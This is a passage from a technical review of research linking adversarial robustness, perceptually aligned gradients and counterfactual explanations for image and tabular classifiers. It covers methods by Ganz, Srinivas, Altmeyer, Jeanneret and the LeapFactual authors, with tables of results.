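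The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack:

| Training | Unaltered images | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Largest change 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
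| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, largest change | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment training therefore produces robustness, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Stronger penalties gave both better-looking gradients and more robustness. With only 5,000 training images from the STL data set, the diffusion directions gave 66.0% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. They also did better than adversarial training on a vision transformer trained from scratch, where they even raised ordinary accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this transformer was too flexible for such a small data set, so any constraint helped.

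The "one image" result is surprising. The direction from a photograph of a truck to one arbitrary photograph of a frog captures little of what makes something look like a frog, yet using it as the target raised accuracy under attack from zero to 46.6%. This suggests the benefit may not require anything as subtle as human-like perception. The difference between two photographs does at least consist of photographic content, whereas a standard gradient looks like static.

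### Slopes in unrealistic directions

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) bases an explanation on roughly this contrast, using the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains realistic inputs. Any small change to an image has a part along the manifold, which leads to another realistic image, and a part perpendicular to it, which does not. The gradient can be split into the same two parts.

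Suppose that realistic images of some object vary in only one respect, a, and that the score rises by 1 for each unit of a. There are also 10,000 directions in which realistic images never vary, and in each of them the network has a leftover slope of +0.02 or −0.02. The squared length of the gradient is then 1 + 10,000 × 0.02² = 5, of which four-fifths lies off the manifold. Now compare the smallest Euclidean step that raises the score by 1 before and after the leftover slopes shrink to a tenth of their size:

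| Leftover slope | Change in a | Change in each other direction | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.45 |
| 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.0019 | 0.98 |

In the first row, most of the change is in the noise. In the second, nearly all of it is in a, which a person can see. The step is also more than twice as long, so the network has become more robust, although its response to a has not changed.

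The first theorem of Srinivas and colleagues states the general relation. If g is the gradient and we add very faint Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the mean squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that lies off the manifold, it is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing the second by the first gives

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

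which is also the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. In the example it falls from 80% to 4%. "Relatively insensitive to unrealistic changes" and "has a gradient that points along realistic ones" are thus the same property, at least for tiny changes. But the theorem doesn't explain why robust training should produce that property. Adversarial attacks and gradient penalties treat every direction alike.

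Their explanation is that a penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of an on-manifold penalty and an off-manifold penalty, and the classification loss counteracts only the first. Flattening the slopes along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, which raises the classification loss, while flattening the other slopes does not. A linear model shows this most clearly. If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the classification loss never changes that pixel's weight, so the weight stays at its random starting value and appears in the gradient as noise. A penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero.

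This account predicts that stronger robust training should first reduce off-manifold sensitivity, with little loss of accuracy, and only later reduce on-manifold sensitivity, which lowers accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated which directions lie along the manifold using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Past a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. All three kinds of training showed this pattern.

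They also measured alignment, which earlier work had judged by looking at pictures. They compared each network's gradient with ∇log p(x|y) from a diffusion model, using a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgements. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels showed the same pattern. More robustness can therefore make explanations worse, because an excessively robust network has lost some of the slopes that distinguish one class from another.

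They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. In the formula that Ganz and colleagues use, the ideal classifier's gradient is ∇log p(x|y) minus ∇log p(x). Leaving out the second term favours gradients that resemble image structure in general, even structure unrelated to the class, whereas their theory predicts that the ideal classifier's gradient contains no such structure. They tested this prediction separately on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found on digits beside a fixed pattern.

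### Counterfactuals for digits and for houses

Most of this work concerns images, where people can see whether a change makes sense. In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured the effect on MNIST digits and tabular Californian housing data. He trained small networks either without attacks or with PGD attacks at three strengths. He then searched for counterfactuals with a method that penalises results the network scores as atypical of the target class, so that each result reflects what the network has learned. He measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to the 100 nearest real examples of that class.

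The search produces two sets of counterfactuals. For one, it stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 50%, just over the boundary. For the other, it continues until the gradient almost vanishes or 1,000 steps have passed, which shows what the network treats as a typical member of the class.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility well past it |
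|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST | Weak PGD | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST | Strong PGD | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing | Standard | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing | Weak PGD | 84.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing | Strong PGD | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

The two data sets use different distances, so only comparisons within one data set make sense. At the boundary, robust training made counterfactuals more plausible on both, and by a larger proportion on housing. Well past the boundary, it made them much more plausible on digits but less plausible on housing. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training pushed the region where the housing network is most confident away from the real data. A slightly altered digit is still the same digit, but a slightly altered row of housing figures can describe a quite different place, so training the network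 to ignore the alteration may teach it something false. The loss of more than eight points of accuracy fits this explanation. The results at the boundary matter more to someone who wants the nearest change that would alter a decision, and those results improved on tabular data too. The study is small, with one tiny network design per data set.

Altmeyer and colleagues use unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples in training, and they also train on the finished ones. They pair each finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class and add to the loss the counterfactual's logit for that class minus the real example's logit. This lowers the network's target-class logit for counterfactuals and raises it for real examples. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel. If a person can't change some feature, such as age, the algorithm copies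 the counterfactual's value for it into the real example. The network then can't use that feature to tell the two apart, and tends to rely on it less.

The average distance from counterfactuals to real examples of the target class was 59% lower than with ordinary training on an artificial data set of concentric circles, about 10% lower on housing and two credit data sets, and 6% lower on MNIST. It did not change significantly on census income data, probably because many of the features are categorical, which made counterfactuals hard to find during training. Protecting age made the required changes to other features 66% smaller on one credit data set and 44% smaller on housing, but 18% larger on the other credit data set. On MNIST, where the protected features were the top and bottom rows of pixels, the required changes were 35% larger. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that small adversarial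 changes could alter the ordinary MNIST network's predictions. Their training removes this weakness, so some of the increase comes from requiring a real change.

The method has other drawbacks. On the census data, the share of searches that reached the desired class fell from 99% to 68%, and a rejected person may prefer an implausible counterfactual to none. Training also takes longer, although using the method only for the second half of training still helped. The networks resisted FGSM and 40-step PGD much better than ordinary networks. In an ablation, training on the unfinished counterfactuals alone substantially improved plausibility on the real tabular data, which makes it harder to attribute the housing results well past the boundary to robust training itself.

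### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

The methods so far require a new network. Jeanneret instead keeps the classifier's weights fixed and puts a filter in front of it. The filter adds a little noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it again, which wipes out faint static but preserves the face or the street. The search goes as follows:

1. Pass the current image through the filter and the result through the classifier.
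2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the desired class, through both the classifier and the filter, and take a PGD step on the image. A penalty keeps the image close to the original.
3. After 50 such steps, mark the regions that have changed most.
4. Regenerate those regions with the diffusion model and restore the original picture everywhere else.

Adversarial noise no longer works as an attack because the filter removes it before the classifier receives the image. The last step matters because the filter also tends to change features unrelated to the target, such as a person's hair when the target is a smile.

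On photographs of celebrities, 99.9% of the finished images changed the classifier's prediction of whether the person was smiling. A separate network detected changes to 2.9 facial attributes on average, compared with 3.7 for an earlier diffusion method from the same group. Each explanation took about 500 passes through the diffusion model, but this was 3.6 times faster than the earlier method. Results were much weaker on ImageNet. For changes between zebras and sorrel horses, the success rate was 81% with one distance penalty and 47% with another. Jeanneret attributes this partly to the classifier's use of the animal's surroundings, which a small edit to the animal does not change.

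### Leaving out the classifier's gradient

Gradients through a generator can fade to almost nothing before the search reaches the target class, especially when other classes lie in between. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not use these gradients. It works on a generator's internal code for an image, a compressed list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild the image.

They first train a second network by flow matching. Pick a random point z₀ and the code z₁ of a real image. The straight path between them is

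z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁,

and a point moving along it has velocity z₁ − z₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from the position, the time t and the class that the classifier assigns to the image. Following the predicted velocities forwards turns random points into codes of that class, and following them backwards turns codes into random points. Because the network receives the class separately, the random point does not need to carry it. It keeps the rest, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit.

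To find a counterfactual, the algorithm moves the image's code a little way backwards under its current class, then forwards under the desired one. The classifier labels the result after each "leap", and the algorithm repeats the process until the label changes. It needs only labels from the classifier, so a person could supply them instead.

On a version of MNIST, 98.7% of the method's results had the desired class, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator. It changed the digits' area, length and thickness less than that search did. On photographs of faces, where a pretrained model replaced a human judge of smiles, the success rate was 70.6% with five leaps and 99.3% with 20. An experiment on galaxies used 250 leaps per image. The method also needs a good generator and a flow network trained on the classifier's own labels, and Cao and colleagues warn that this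 training takes much more computation when the generator's codes are long.

### Which model the picture describes

A sceptic can object that the recognisable changes in all of these experiments come from something other than the classifier under study. The standard network's own gradient produced visual noise. If we retrain the network, the recognisable picture describes the retrained network, not the original. If we add a generator trained on faces, its training already explains why we get faces.

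For retrained networks, the objection is correct about past decisions. In the work of Ganz and colleagues, the network adversarially trained under the Euclidean norm is almost seven percentage points less accurate than the standard one, so the two disagree on at least that share of images, and an explanation of one may be wrong about the other. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that they want to require the model itself to have plausible explanations, rather than find flattering ones for whatever model a company has. That is a good answer for a lender choosing its next model, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the old model has already refused.

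For generators, Jeanneret replies that the classifier's weights never change, and the finished image does receive the new label. But an image covered in static can also receive the new label, so passing that check doesn't show that the generator's change matters more to the classifier than the thousands of others it could have made. The result also depends on the filter's details. When the finishing stage used a finer version of the diffusion process than the search had used, the success rate for smiles fell from nearly 100% to 93%.

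The best evidence against the objection comes from tests on real photographs, without the generator. Jeanneret noticed that many counterfactuals that changed an age classifier's prediction from "young" to "old" had added a frown. The team photographed a person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's prediction changed. The counterfactuals for smiling suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. The team tested only a few photographs, but no diffusion model had altered them, so the weaknesses they reveal belong to the classifier. Anyone who uses a generator to explain a model could likewise treat its images as hypotheses and test them on real inputs.

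With *LeapFactual* the objection has more force, because one version of the method deliberately leaves the classifier behind. After the label has changed, it makes further leaps that add more of the target class, in order to cross the true boundary between the classes as well as the classifier's. Cao and colleagues call these results reliable, and an experiment on photographs of galaxies supports the name. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of the data, made counterfactuals for it and added them to its training set, each labelled with its target class:

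| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-fifth of the real images | 81.1% |
| The same, plus ordinary counterfactuals | 79.7% |
| The same, plus "reliable" counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| All the real images | 85.3% |

The ordinary counterfactuals made the classifier worse, which suggests that many were mislabelled because they had crossed the weak classifier's boundary without becoming a different type of galaxy. By Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification, those would be adversarial examples, even though they look like galaxies and contain no static. The "reliable" counterfactuals are better training data, but this also makes them less informative about where this classifier's decision changes. They suit an astronomer who wants to know how galaxy types differ, but an auditor looking for the classifier's mistakes should use the ordinary ones.

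Altmeyer and colleagues found a related problem when they compared counterfactual search methods for use in training. Searching through a generator's codes gave smaller and less consistent improvements than penalising departures from what the network had learned, and sometimes made counterfactuals less plausible. They had expected this because such counterfactuals depend heavily on the quality of the generator, and a network can learn little about its own faults from images produced by another model.

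### What the noise is

Whether a filter hides something important depends on what the noise in a standard gradient is. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, much of it serves no purpose and remains because training never tests the network's response in unrealistic directions. Ganz and colleagues cite a related idea from Shamir and others, that a standard network's boundary runs very close to the data manifold, with shallow dimples around the training examples. The shortest way across the boundary is then to leave the manifold. A two-dimensional toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues is consistent with this idea. A standard network and one trained for alignment both classified every test point correctly, but the standard network's boundary ran very close to the data. PGD reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero and the other network's to 75.5%.

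*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues instead that the static contains patterns that people can't see but that predict the class, in new images as well as in the training data. The main evidence comes from a network trained only on adversarially altered images, each labelled with the attack's target class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. It could not have learned to do this from slopes that were merely left over. Following this view, Senthilkumar takes his results at the boundary as a sign that robust training makes networks separate classes by features that people recognise.

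If the static comes from leftover slopes, removing it should not affect accuracy, but if it comes from predictive patterns, removing it should lower accuracy. The evidence is mixed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, off-manifold sensitivity fell well before accuracy dropped steeply. Weak adversarial training did not lower the MNIST networks' accuracy. But every robust ResNet-18 in the table from Ganz and colleagues lost between 7 and 15 points of accuracy.

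Both accounts may be partly true, and the measurements can't easily separate them. An autoencoder that compresses images discards faint patterns first, including any that predict the class. A test that relies on the autoencoder would count those patterns as off the manifold, along with the slopes that really are left over.
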